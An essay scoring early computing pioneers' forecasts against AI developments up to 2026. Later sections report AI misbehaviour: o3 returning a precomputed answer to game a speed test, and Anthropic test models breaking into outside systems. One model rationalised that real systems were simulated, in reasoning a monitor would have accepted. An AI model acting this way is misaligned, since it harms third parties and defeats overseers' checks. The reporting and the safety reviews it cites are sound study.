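Licklider thought that the gap between human and computer languages might be the most serious obstacle to symbiosis. Instructions to a computer, he wrote, specify individual steps and their order, while instructions to a person specify a goal, supply or imply a motive, and include a criterion for knowing when the task is done. He gave the example of travel, noting that few people leave Boston for Los Angeles with a detailed itinerary. Adapting Wiener's idea of feedback, he described such travellers as trying continually to reduce the amount by which they are "not yet in the smog".

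Licklider saw two routes to computers that accept goals. The first was problem-solving, "hill-climbing" and self-organising programs. A hill-climbing program makes small changes to its attempt and keeps those that bring it closer to the goal. Such programs had so far produced only demonstrations, but he expected that computers would "in due course" devise their own procedures for reaching stated goals. The second route was to give people a stock of ready-made routines that they could call by name and string together as they worked, like words in speech. He thought this route was simpler, neglected and likely to come sooner. He was right that it would come sooner, since people were running programs by typing their names long before they could hand a computer a goal.

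In December 2023 Karpathy judged that programming had not developed as Licklider hinted it would. It was still "imperative", meaning that programmers wrote out the steps, though in friendlier languages such as Python. He also considered the AI programs that Licklider cited to be false starts, because they relied on hand-written logic. Most of them did, but Licklider also cited Farley and Clark's 1954 simulation of self-organising systems, an early neural network and so a distant ancestor of today's models.

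By January 2026 Karpathy was advising programmers who work with AI agents to do almost exactly what Licklider had described: "Don't tell it what to do, give it success criteria and watch it go." These success criteria are the same thing as Licklider's criterion. *January 2026* (2026), an issue of the newsletter Code with Andrea, quotes this advice, along with his view that agents crossed a threshold around December 2025 and caused a "phase shift" in software engineering.

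Today's AI agents combine Licklider's two routes. Training improves the underlying model through many small adjustments, a form of hill-climbing, and the model calls tools, which are ready-made routines with names. The model now picks the routines, a task Licklider expected a human operator to do.

Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about these agents, described how a finished program should behave and told an agent to write the tests and then the code. The agent could then run the tests, see which failed, change the code and try again, reducing its distance from the goal as the Los Angeles traveller does. Willison also quotes a Google engineer whose agent took a short description of a problem and generated in an hour what the engineer's team had built over the previous year. The engineer called the result imperfect and a toy version, but it still goes far beyond a demonstration in principle.

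### When to score

The verdict on programming therefore reversed in about two years. The verdict on military problems has weakened too. Karpathy doubted in 2023 that machines alone could yet solve problems of military significance, but the Anthropic models that broke into outside systems in 2026 showed an ability any armed force would value. Speech recognition had a similar reversal. *Rest in Peas* (2010), an essay on the field's "unrecognized death", observed that accuracy had stopped improving in 2001 without reaching human levels. Neural networks restarted progress within a few years of the essay.

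A forecast can also become less accurate over time, as the one about permanent memory did. Claims about what will be common or necessary can become true or false as habits and prices change. But a claim that something will exist, with no deadline, stays true once someone builds the thing. Late scoring therefore favours writers who give no dates, and Licklider's "in due course" benefited from a wait of more than sixty years. Only claims with dates are settled for good by the passage of time, and Licklider's dated claims did badly.

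| Claim | Kind | Verdict | Did other specialists expect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many users will share one large computer | Capability | Hit | Yes, engineers were already building such systems |
| Fast lines will link computing centres into a network | Capability | Hit | Unclear |
| Thinking centres will do the work of libraries by 1970–75 | Date | Miss | Unclear |
| Computers will not store the whole technical literature | Capability | Miss | Probably, given the price of memory |
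| Permanent memory will become more and more important | Mechanism | Partial hit | Unclear |
| A person and a computer will draw and write on one surface | Capability | Hit | Partly, laboratories had begun work |
| Effective interaction will require such a surface | Mechanism | Miss | Unclear |
| Teams controlling vehicles will share computer-driven wall displays | Capability | Hit | Yes, several designers |
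| Company presidents will use computers only as a hobby | Consequence | Miss | Unclear |
| Specialists will be the ones who use computers directly in offices | Consequence | Miss | Probably, as this was normal in 1960 |
| Military control centres will need speech recognition | Consequence | Partial hit | Unclear |
| Computers will recognise 2,000 spoken words | Capability | Hit, by 1983 | Yes |
| They will do so in about five years | Date | Miss | Yes, Licklider was reporting their estimate |
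| Programs will recognise speech without much knowledge of it | Mechanism | Hit | Some did, but many still disagreed in the 1970s |
| Computers will devise their own procedures for stated goals | Capability | Hit | Yes, among AI researchers |
| Routines that people call by name will arrive before that | Date | Hit | Few, since he called this route neglected |

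## Did people and computers form the thinking partnership that was forecast?

Engineers built most of the equipment Licklider asked for, though much of it came late. He wanted it for a particular working relationship between people and computers, which the first four parts of his article describe. People could own all the equipment without having that relationship.

### What Licklider meant by partnership

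In Licklider's symbiosis, the person and the computer both contribute to the thinking. He distinguished this from two arrangements that already existed. In "mechanically extended man", a person supplies all the initiative and judgement, and the machine extends an arm or an eye. In the other, engineers try to automate a task completely, fall short, and leave the remainder to people who are "there more to help than to be helped".

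Besides speed, Licklider wanted computers to help people formulate problems. A computer of 1960 followed a procedure a programmer had written and stopped when it reached a case the programmer had not foreseen. That suited people who already knew what to ask, but Licklider cared more about those who did not, and he quoted the mathematician Henri Poincaré: "The question is, 'What is the question?'" He thought such people would do better by trial and error, with a computer showing them flaws in their reasoning.

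His evidence was a record of his own working hours in 1957, most of which he had spent preparing to think. In one case he had to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise. No two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way, so he spent several hours converting their figures. Once they were comparable, he saw the answer in a few seconds. He also admitted that he chose problems largely by whether the clerical work was feasible. The record was rough, because he gave up on detailed notes when note-taking was becoming his main activity, but it led him to propose a clear division of work between people and computers.

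Licklider expected people to set the goals, ask the questions, form hypotheses, think of mechanisms, vaguely remember relevant earlier work, deal with very unlikely events and judge the results. Computers would turn the hypotheses into models, test them against data, run simulations and plot graphs. They might also do some diagnosis, pattern-matching and recognition of what is relevant, but with "a clearly secondary status". He qualified only one of these roles, saying that people would set the goals "at least in the early years".

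Licklider conceded that machines would dominate thinking in the distant future, partly to avoid arguing with AI enthusiasts. He expected a "fairly long interim" before then, in which people and computers working together would make the main intellectual advances. He said this period could last 10 to 500 years, a range so wide that it is practically impossible to prove wrong.

### Engelbart's larger system

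Licklider divided the work between person and computer, whereas Engelbart wanted to improve a whole system of person, language, tools, methods and training. He used "language" to mean the concepts and symbols a person thinks with, and "methods" to mean the procedures for using them. People can only work through limited senses and limited means of acting, so Engelbart studied how language, tools, methods and training already help them get around those limits.

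The components depend on one another. Engelbart illustrated this by having someone write with a pencil tied to a brick, which was slow and clumsy. He reasoned that if all pencils were like that, people would keep different records and perhaps think differently. Improving a simple task also changes the more complex tasks that rely on it. If a writer can move a paragraph without retyping the page, drafting by rearranging old text becomes practical, which changes how the writer develops an argument. So giving people a better tool without changing their methods and training would waste much of its value.

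The computer industry adopted many of Engelbart's tools, including on-screen editing, links between documents, and the mouse, which he developed after his 1962 report, but it mostly left out the rest of his system. His group used a keyset, a small keyboard on which the user pressed several keys at once. According to *Douglas Carl Engelbart*, a set of notes on his work, the keyset never became as popular as the mouse. The 1962 report also imagined people writing arguments as networks of separate statements, with links showing which statement supports which, but few people write this way.

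The Doug Engelbart Institute's *A Field Guide to 'Augmenting Human Intellect'* concludes that research and market forces took a different path and fell far short of what Engelbart described. The institute exists to promote his ideas, but it is clearly right about training. Companies sold more computers by making them usable without training, and language models have taken this further by letting people type requests in ordinary words.

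### Two tests of a partnership

A person and a machine working together can do better than the person alone but worse than the machine alone. Suppose the person answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, the machine answers 80, and the two together answer 76. It would be true to say that the machine improves the person's work, even though the machine would give more correct answers without the person.

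The pair could score 76 if the person changed 14 of the machine's answers, correcting 5 mistakes and spoiling 9 right answers, since 80 + 5 − 9 = 76. The person helps only by correcting more answers than he or she spoils. The potential gain is still large. If the two make mistakes independently, both are wrong on only 0.3 × 0.2 = 6 per cent of the questions, so a person who always knew which answer to trust would score 94.

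Licklider explicitly predicted that the partnership would pass the easier test, writing that it would perform intellectual operations "much more effectively than man alone". The interim period he forecast also requires it to pass the harder one, because people would have no reason to take part in the main advances if machines did better alone than with people.

### Chess and the experiments up to 2023

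Chess players ran an early, informal version of both tests. In 1998, the year after he lost to IBM's Deep Blue, world champion Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in a match where both could consult a computer. In 2005, an online tournament admitted any combination of people and machines. Two American amateurs using three ordinary computers won it, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov concluded that a good process for working with machines could matter more than the strength of the player or the machine, as one would expect from Engelbart's emphasis on methods and training.

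The advantage did not last, because chess programs became so strong that a person who overruled them was more likely to spoil a good move than to correct a bad one. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, which had learned by playing against itself, beat the leading program, Stockfish, winning 28 games of 100 and losing none. The tournaments were not controlled experiments, so nobody can date the change exactly, but people clearly added something for perhaps fifteen years.

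For other tasks, the meta-analysis *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary) better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone. Like the invented pair above, the typical pair therefore passed the first test and failed the second.

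Combining people with AI tended to lower performance on tasks that involved making a decision. Combinations did better on tasks that involved creating something, though few of the experiments covered creative work. Adding the AI usually helped when people were better than the AI at the task, but adding a person usually hurt when the AI was better.

These experiments all predate today's agents, and many of them tested systems that offered a recommendation for a person to accept or reject. But if the pattern still holds, partnerships will fail the second test in more and more fields as AI improves.

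### A trial with social scientists

In March 2026, researchers at Anthropic recruited quantitative social scientists who had not yet adopted coding agents. They gave a random 400 of them two months of Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs, then surveyed them and a control group without the same access for six months. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports that the 400 used AI more than the control group for cleaning data (34 against 25 per cent), for analysis (42 against 35) and for checking whether results survive a change of method (39 against 28). They also started 14 per cent more empirical projects, but had not submitted or posted more papers.

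Six months is short for social science, and some of the extra projects may still become papers. Many people in the control group also used AI, so the trial measured the effect of better access to AI rather than of AI itself. Even so, the result is less favorable to AI than a comparison Anthropic also made, in which researchers who had chosen to adopt agents produced more research than those who had not. The adopters may have been more productive to begin with.

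Engelbart's framework offers another explanation for the missing papers. The researchers received a tool, but the rest of their working system, including the slow parts of writing and reviewing, stayed much the same.

### Who does the clerical work now

Computers have taken over much of the labour that filled Licklider's days. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) examined 207,000 research sessions. Data analysis made up about a third of the chat sessions and nearly half of those with the coding agent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). The scientists surveyed thought developing ideas and gathering data mattered more to their results than analysing it. People are therefore handing over roughly the work Licklider wanted computers to do.

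People who work with AI have a new chore, checking its output. Codreanu told Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that among the surveyed scientists who save time with AI, 89 per cent spend more than a tenth of the time saved checking its output, and 46 per cent spend more than a quarter. Licklider expected people to judge the machine's contributions, but he did not foresee how much of their time this would take.

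In the same survey, about 44 per cent of the scientists said that their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as experiments and data collection, and 41 per cent reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Hall notes that the researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have over-represented heavy users of AI. The reported shift resembles Licklider's experience. In 1957 he picked problems according to what he could calculate, and many scientists in 2026 have to pick them according to what a laboratory can test.

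### Who asks the question

The division of labour has changed most in forming hypotheses, a task Licklider assigned to people. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 scientists sent to OpenAI's ChatGPT. The scientists often asked the model what to investigate when they were exploring a broad direction, but when they were developing a specific research question, they usually supplied the idea and asked the model to improve or evaluate it.

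*科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, reports that in the study's messages about ideas, scientists brought a specific question in 35 per cent, asked the model to refine an existing idea in 36 per cent, and asked it to propose a question in 23 per cent. People still come up with most of the questions themselves, at least among these volunteers for an OpenAI programme. Licklider hoped computers would help people formulate questions, but having computers propose them goes beyond his plan.

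It is less clear how good AI's own ideas are. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) describes an evaluation in which scientists were invited to judge ideas that language models had derived from their recent preprints, 121,640 in all. The 6,749 scientists who took part rated the ideas for novelty, feasibility and likelihood of being true. Models built to reason at length produced a wider range of ideas than simpler ones, but none proposed a null hypothesis, the idea that something has no effect, unless asked.

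The evaluation also casts doubt on the human judges, who preferred ideas that resembled their own and valued likely ideas over novel ones. Licklider may therefore have been right that people would do the judging, but this does not show that they are good at it. Evans found that automated judges agreed only weakly with the experts, so they were not an easy substitute.

A small experiment points to a more specific weakness in choosing where to look. In *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery* (2026), AI systems chose which measurements to make as they tried to discover the law behind a simulated system with three variables. When Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 took measurements at three or more positions across the crucial range, it recovered the true law in 10 trials out of 10. The difficulty was deciding to measure there, because a smooth curve fitted the early data well and nothing suggested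 that a narrow feature lay in the gap between measurements. The suggested remedy is to spread the early measurements more widely, so choosing where to look may not remain a human advantage for long.

### A proof that reversed the roles

In theoretical computer science, a model has done the part of the work that Licklider reserved for people. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps, and for decades nobody had improved the exponent, so specialists conjectured that nobody could. They made a similar conjecture about finding the shortest routes between all points in a network, for which the standard method takes about n³ steps, and used both conjectures to argue that many other problems were hard too.

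*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both conjectures with methods that take about n^1.9992 and n^2.9995 steps. For a list of a million numbers, the first method saves only about 1 per cent, even ignoring constant factors, but any improvement in the exponent refutes the conjecture.

The new algorithm multiplies two long, thin tables of numbers when only some entries of the result are needed. It uses a 1982 method by Don Coppersmith but skips the operations that serve only the unwanted entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other starting points, without success.

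Anthropic's Claude found the algorithm. An Anthropic employee had asked an internal research model to check and improve some cryptographic constructions whose security depends on a related problem being hard. The model instead developed a fast algorithm, in a session that produced 16 million tokens (fragments of text) with no human input. Anthropic gave the result to the two researchers, who simplified and strengthened it, replaced one of the model's steps with known results, and extended the method to answer requests that arrive one at a time. A model then checked the main results in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof.

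This nearly reverses the division of labour that Licklider proposed in 1960. A person chose the general area, but the machine departed from the assigned task, came up with the mechanism and later checked the proof. People made the result clearer and worked out more of its consequences. Licklider had also hoped that people and computers would be coupled "very tightly", but the crucial session ran without people.

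People and the machine were partners in this result, but people made much of their contribution before the machine started. The machine's algorithm solves a problem about triangles in networks. It refutes the two conjectures because theorists had spent years proving that a fast method for that problem would yield fast methods for the others. They had proved these links to show that the problems were hard.

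Other mathematical results of 2026 had a simpler division of labour, in which people supplied the question and AI solved it. Willison quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who had worked on an open problem for several weeks before Claude Opus 4.6 solved it. Willison also quotes OpenAI's account of how its agents resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid motion, about 88 hours after the first agents started. OpenAI had begun the effort after hearing a rumour that turned out to concern other mathematicians' work. This fits Licklider's expectation that people would "supply the motivations".

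### Is the interim ending?

The thinking partnership between people and computers is over in chess. In mathematics and theoretical computer science, it is ending for one kind of work, finding proofs. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that these two fields moved first largely because proofs are easy to check, and it expects other fields to speed up only as they remove their own obstacles to testing.

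Celik (2026) argues in *The Socratic PAUSE* that AI cannot give the final justification for its own claims, and that agreement between AI models is not independent confirmation. This objection is much weaker for a proof in Lean, because a program that is not an AI checks the steps independently. People still need to confirm that the formal statement matches the question they meant to ask, and they decide whether the answer matters. Willison reports that the mathematician Terence Tao expects collaborations in which people do the creative parts and AI does most of the technical work. That is close to Licklider's division, but the 3SUM result already included a creative step by the machine.

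Celik's objection is much stronger in the laboratory sciences. A predicted function for a protein remains a guess until somebody makes the protein and tests it. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that laboratories can automate some experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. Google's Co-Scientist generates biomedical hypotheses and ranks them through debate between AI agents, but experts still chose which ones to test in the laboratory, according to *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026).

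Judging what is interesting also remains partly a human job. The physicist Matthew Schwartz used Claude to build a toolkit for exact calculations and found that it could connect his methods to ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. In *Claude-shaped science*, Schwartz (2026) recounts that many of these connections were correct but unremarkable until specialists steered the work towards questions that mattered in their fields.

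The interim therefore continues in most experimental science, though perhaps not in the form Licklider wanted. If machines propose more hypotheses than anyone can test, and scientists spend their days running the experiments and checking the machines' output, those scientists will resemble the people he described in half-automated systems, who do the work engineers have not yet automated. The experts who choose among Co-Scientist's hypotheses differ because they still decide what is worth finding out.

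| Claim | Kind | Verdict | Did other specialists expect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with computers will think much more effectively than people alone | Capability | Hit | Some, including Engelbart |
| Computers will help people formulate questions | Capability | Hit | Few, since most used them on problems already formulated |
| Computers will take over most of the clerical work of research | Capability | Hit | Probably |
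| People will set the goals | Mechanism | Hit, so far | Yes |
| People will form the hypotheses | Mechanism | Partial hit | Probably |
| People will judge the results | Mechanism | Partial hit, since computers now check proofs | Probably |
| Computers will be secondary in recognising what is relevant | Mechanism | Partial hit | Unclear |
| People and computers will work in very close, real-time contact | Mechanism | Partial hit, since agents often work alone | Some, including Engelbart |
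| The partnership will arrive "in not too many years" | Date | Miss | Unclear |
| People and computers together will make the main advances during a long interim | Consequence | Partial hit | Some, including Good |
| Machines alone will eventually outdo the brain at most tasks | Capability | Partial hit | Yes, among AI enthusiasts |
| Machines alone will do much militarily significant thinking from about 1980 | Date | Miss | Yes, it was an Air Force study group's estimate |
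| The years of useful partnership will number 15, or 10, or 500 | Date | Unscorable | Unclear |
| Engelbart: better tools will need new methods and training to give their full value | Mechanism | Partial hit | Few |
| Engelbart: people will write arguments as networks of linked statements | Capability | Miss as a common practice | Few |
| Engelbart: gains in thinking could match those in travel since the horse | Capability | Unscorable, for want of a measure | Few |

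## What did Wiener, Ashby and Good foresee about learning machines and work?

Licklider expected machines to outdo people only in the distant future, but Wiener thought they had already begun to. By 1960 an IBM checkers (draughts) program could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. Wiener, Ashby and Good each drew a different conclusion from the prospect of such machines.

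### How a program escapes its programmer

Wiener began his 1960 article by disputing the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine except what people have put into it. The belief was comforting because it implied that machines would always stay under their makers' control. He argued against it by explaining how the checkers program learned.

The simplest game-playing program scores each legal move by adding up a few factors, such as pieces won and freedom to move, each multiplied by a fixed weight. It plays the move with the highest score, and its opponents soon learn its habits. Between games, a learning program reviews the record of past games, looks for the weights that would best have separated wins from losses, and then plays with those weights. The programmer chose the factors, but not the new weights or the resulting moves. People who had played against such programs told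 Wiener that the programs showed originality in both their weights and their moves.

When a machine learns, its designer therefore understands less of what it is doing. Wiener allowed that people might in principle come to understand any machine they built, but he thought this could take them longer than the machine needed to finish its task. The problem is greater with today's neural networks, whose developers can inspect every adjustable value and still cannot explain in detail why a network gave a particular answer.

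Wiener passed on his friends' forecast that a machine would play master-level chess in 10 to 25 years. The Bell Labs machine Belle earned a master's rating 23 years later, in 1983.

### Knowing when to switch it off

Wiener next argued that people can control a machine only if they learn what it is doing in time to correct it. He compared operators who lack this information to patients with locomotor ataxia, who have healthy muscles but cannot stand because they get no signals about the muscles' position. An off switch is useless to an operator who does not know when to press it. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before the owner learned that production should have stopped six months earlier.

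The factory's second fault is that its owner wanted profit but asked for bottles. Wiener illustrated this with W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory machine. He also applied the point to nuclear war, for which a machine's makers could train it only on war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and destroy the country.

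Unforeseen methods, speed and a badly stated goal are ordinary properties, but together they can make a machine dangerous even if it has no ambitions of its own. People have time to correct a slow machine with a bad goal, and a fast one with the right goal may do no harm.

Wiener also expected intelligence and subservience to conflict in machines as they improved. Slave owners, he wrote, wanted their slaves to be both intelligent and subservient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together".

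### The wrong purpose in practice

Some recent cases closely resemble the bottle factory. In June 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reported that OpenAI's model o3, when asked for a faster program, found the correct answer that the scoring system had already calculated and returned that. The model met both scoring criteria, speed and correctness, without doing the work.

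The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 are more serious. Its testers had given each model a fictional scenario and asked it to retrieve secret information from a target machine. The instructions did not state which systems were off limits. The models worked without human intervention in runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic discovered the incidents by searching its records afterwards. Its first search, of about 141,000 records, missed a case from January 2026 that was found only in August, so human criticism came long after the act, as Wiener had feared.

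Anthropic found that the models had pursued no goals beyond the task and had not tried to conceal what they did. It identified two faults, which it called recklessness and biased reasoning. Recklessness, meaning a willingness to cause harm to finish the task, is close to what Wiener described.

Wiener's account does not cover biased reasoning. One model, Claude Mythos 5, repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. Researchers restarted it from points in the record and strengthened the signs that the surroundings were real, but its behaviour hardly changed until the evidence became unambiguous. Copies shown the same signs without the earlier history were much more likely to recognise a real system. The genies in Wiener's stories take a wish too literally, whereas this model interpreted evidence in whatever way let the task continue. An automatic monitor that read the model's reasoning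 accepted its argument and would have missed the incident.

Other findings weaken Wiener's case. A second model stopped as soon as it identified its target as real, although it usually carried on when researchers repeated the situation. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models took harmful actions about 30 per cent of the time, against about 80 per cent for Mythos 5, so the fault does not always get worse with each new model. Anthropic also found that its live blocking monitors caught such behaviour reliably. Wiener assumed that slow human beings would have to supervise machines, but software can do so at the machine's own speed, provided that the machine does not persuade it to allow harmful actions.

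In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the company's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models was low as of July 2026. "Misalignment" here means that an AI system acts against its makers' intentions. They agreed with the claim, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and only secondarily because of safeguards or training. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing. Their main reason makes the conclusion less reassuring, because a risk that is low due to limited abilities will rise as those abilities improve, as Wiener expected.

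### Ashby's cheap answers

Four years before Wiener wrote about machines that choose badly, Ashby asked how a machine could choose better than its designer. He began by noting that answers are easy to produce at random. The equation cos²x + sin²x = 1 contains 13 symbols. If each could be any of 50 signs, there are 50¹³ possible strings, or about 2⁷³, so a sequence of about 73 yes-or-no choices can spell out the equation. Air molecules also produce a sequence of two-way choices, because they bounce left or right when they collide. Ashby calculated that the molecules in each cubic centimetre of air spell out the equation more than 100,000 times a second.

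Movements in the air also spell out every false equation of the same length. Ashby equated intelligence with selection. In his view, a child who doodles symbols becomes a mathematician by learning to reject the wrong ones, and so produces less as he becomes more selective.

Selection can be measured in bits, or yes-or-no decisions, and choosing one of N equally likely items takes log₂N bits. Ashby imagined choosing between two plumbers, Brown and Green, which is a one-bit selection. A secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the directory, a selection of 15.6 bits, so the first choice has been amplified. In the same way, a designer can state briefly what would count as a solution and leave a machine to find it among a vast number of possibilities.

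Ashby had already built a small example, the Homeostat. It had four linked boxes, each with a needle meant to stay in the centre. Whenever the needles strayed, the machine switched to another setting from a random collection of about 300,000, and it stopped when it reached one that kept all four needles steady. Ashby had not worked out in advance which settings would do this.

Ashby spent half his paper on the objection that such a search could take for ever. Suppose a problem has 1,000 parts, each with 100 options. Testing all 100¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations at one a second would take a number of years nearly 2,000 digits long, and testing a million every microsecond would hardly shorten that number. But if each part could be settled separately, there would be only 1,000 × 100 = 100,000 tests, which would take little more than a day at one a second.

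Real problems fall between these extremes, and Ashby listed several ways to shorten the search. A model can replace the real thing, as when astronomers found Neptune in a few months by calculation instead of sweeping the sky with a telescope. Past experience can rule out whole regions. Continuity also helps, because where small changes have small effects, a searcher can tell which direction leads to improvement. The practical value of Ashby's paper lay in these shortcuts. Time's *Intelligence Amplifier* presented the machine to the public by comparing it to a bulldozer, whose engine multiplies its driver's strength.

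### Generating and testing today

Training a neural network relies on continuity. A small change to any of the network's adjustable values changes its errors only slightly, so software can calculate, for all the values at once, whether to raise or lower each one to reduce the errors. Training can therefore set hundreds of billions of values without trying out their combinations. Ashby made the general point about continuity in 1956, though he did not describe this procedure.

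Many current systems also generate candidates and test them, much as he proposed. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, a language model suggests changes to a computer program, a separate program scores each version, and the best versions become the starting points for the next round. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best previous general method, which dates from 1969.

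The main departure from Ashby is in how possibilities are generated. He was content to use a noisy vacuum tube, because he thought that producing possibilities was easy and only choosing among them took intelligence. Most of a language model's suggestions are at least sensible, because training has done much of the selecting before the search begins. Training uses Ashby's shortcut of drawing on past experience, on a scale he did not imagine.

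He was right that success then depends on the test. Suppose a model answers a hard question correctly once in 100 attempts. After 300 independent attempts, the chance of at least one correct answer is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. A perfect test would pick out any correct answers. If the test also passed one in 100 wrong answers, about half of the answers it passed would be wrong. The method therefore suits proofs and computer programs, which are easy to test.

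Ashby had social and economic problems in mind. His example was a search for a form of society with fewer than 100,000 people unemployed, fewer than 10 violent crimes a week, and an income of at least £500 a year for every family. Wiener's warning applies here, because a police state with labour camps might meet all three conditions, and a machine that amplified the selection would find it as readily as any other solution. No one can test thousands of societies, either. Ashby claimed only that success in this field was "not impossible".

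### Good's explosion

Ashby's machine solves the problems people give it, and Good asked what would happen if one of those problems was to design a better machine. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), based on a lecture at IBM the previous December, Good supposed that a machine good enough to set off his "explosion" might cost $100 million, after which people would no longer need to work. He thought the result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, so it was important to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. He said little about how to do this, a problem Wiener took up a year later.

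In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) suggested that engineers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine equal to a human baby would cost many times more, but one equal to the baby Newton would cost only a little more than that. People would educate the baby Newton machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good called the resulting progress "explosive", meaning faster than any science had ever made. He noted that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead.

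He attached a date to the idea four times.

| Published | Good's forecast | Dates implied | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A really useful artificial brain in "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2" | 1972 to 1989, centred on 1979 | 20 |
| 1962 | An explosive development in science in 1978 | 1978 | 16 |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, "more probable than not", within the twentieth century | By 2000 | Up to 35 |
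| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take 10 years | 1984 to 2004 | 24 |

Muehlhauser (2016) collected these statements in a study of past AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. All four forecasts failed, though they were not all about the same thing, since a "really useful" brain is less than an ultraintelligent machine. Between 1962 and 1970, Good moved his central date 16 years later, so the expected wait grew by eight years. Three of the four dates were 15 to 25 years ahead, a range that Armstrong and colleagues found common among AI forecasters. Other pioneers of the period were just as hopeful.

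Good's reasoning explains the error. He expected electronic components to run about a million times faster than neurons within ten years, and he thought engineers could improve on evolution, which he called wasteful and blind. He was broadly right about the speed, but he did not separately estimate how long it would take to discover how to train a large network or to collect enough material to train it on. In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), he still expected the machine within a few decades, and he proposed an association to deal with its dangers. METR is an organisation of roughly that kind.

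### The forecast he made in case he was wrong

Good also described in 1962 what would happen if machine intelligence hit a ceiling, which he thought unlikely. Machines would then be "merely fantastically useful" for finding information and for other work combining modest intelligence with an immense memory. They would transform research, translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, though most results would look uninspired by the standards of gifted people. This describes the language models of about 2023 well, and better than anything he wrote about the intelligence explosion. Models have since passed that ceiling in mathematics.

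In the same article, he also guessed that people would be able to program computers in ordinary typed language if, and only if, nearly perfect machine translation became possible, because both required a deep grasp of meaning. The two abilities did arrive together, in the same systems. He expected a machine to learn from demonstrations combined with reward and punishment, and then from conversation. Today's training is similar, though the conversation mostly comes last and the model never passes through anything like a lizard stage.

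Good was wrong to think in 1959 that no artificial brain would be really useful until it was close to the critical size for an explosion. He therefore expected the change from no very good machines to a great many to be very quick. More than a billion people found AI useful before anything like an explosion had happened. Good wanted researchers to simulate intelligence on ordinary computers because this would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt, and the transition has been longer than he feared.

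### What would it cost?

Good estimated that his 1978 machine would cost 10^(8.7 ± 1.0) dollars, or about $500 million, with a range of $50 million to $5 billion. American consumer prices have risen about elevenfold since 1962, so in today's money his estimate is about $5.5 billion, with a range of $550 million to $55 billion.

Developers rarely publish what they spend on a model. Sam Altman of OpenAI said GPT-4, released in 2023, cost more than $100 million to train. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in 2024 that some models then in training cost about $1 billion, and he expected costs of $10 billion or more within a few years. By those figures, GPT-4 may fall below Good's range, and the strongest models of 2026 probably fall inside it. Good's estimate is a modest success, because the top of his range is 100 times the bottom, and training is only part of what a developer spends on research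 and data centres.

Good estimated that the human cortex has about 10 billion neurons with perhaps 100 dendrites (the branches that receive signals) each, or a trillion dendrites in all. At his total of $500 million, each would cost a twentieth of a cent. Kimi K2, a Chinese model released in 2025, has about a trillion adjustable values. An adjustable value is not a dendrite, and nobody has yet built an ultraintelligent machine whose cost could test his estimate, but his brain-based guess at the necessary size looks far better than his dates.

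### How much AI research does AI do?

Good's intelligence explosion depends on machines taking over the design of machines, and this has partly happened. AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. In a June progress report, METR (2026) described a test in which agents must recreate complex programs in a different programming language without seeing the original code. The agents could complete some tasks that would take people weeks.

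It is harder to say how much faster AI research has become as a result. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold for automated research. METR had wide access to Anthropic's private data for this work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine them. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Outsiders therefore have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

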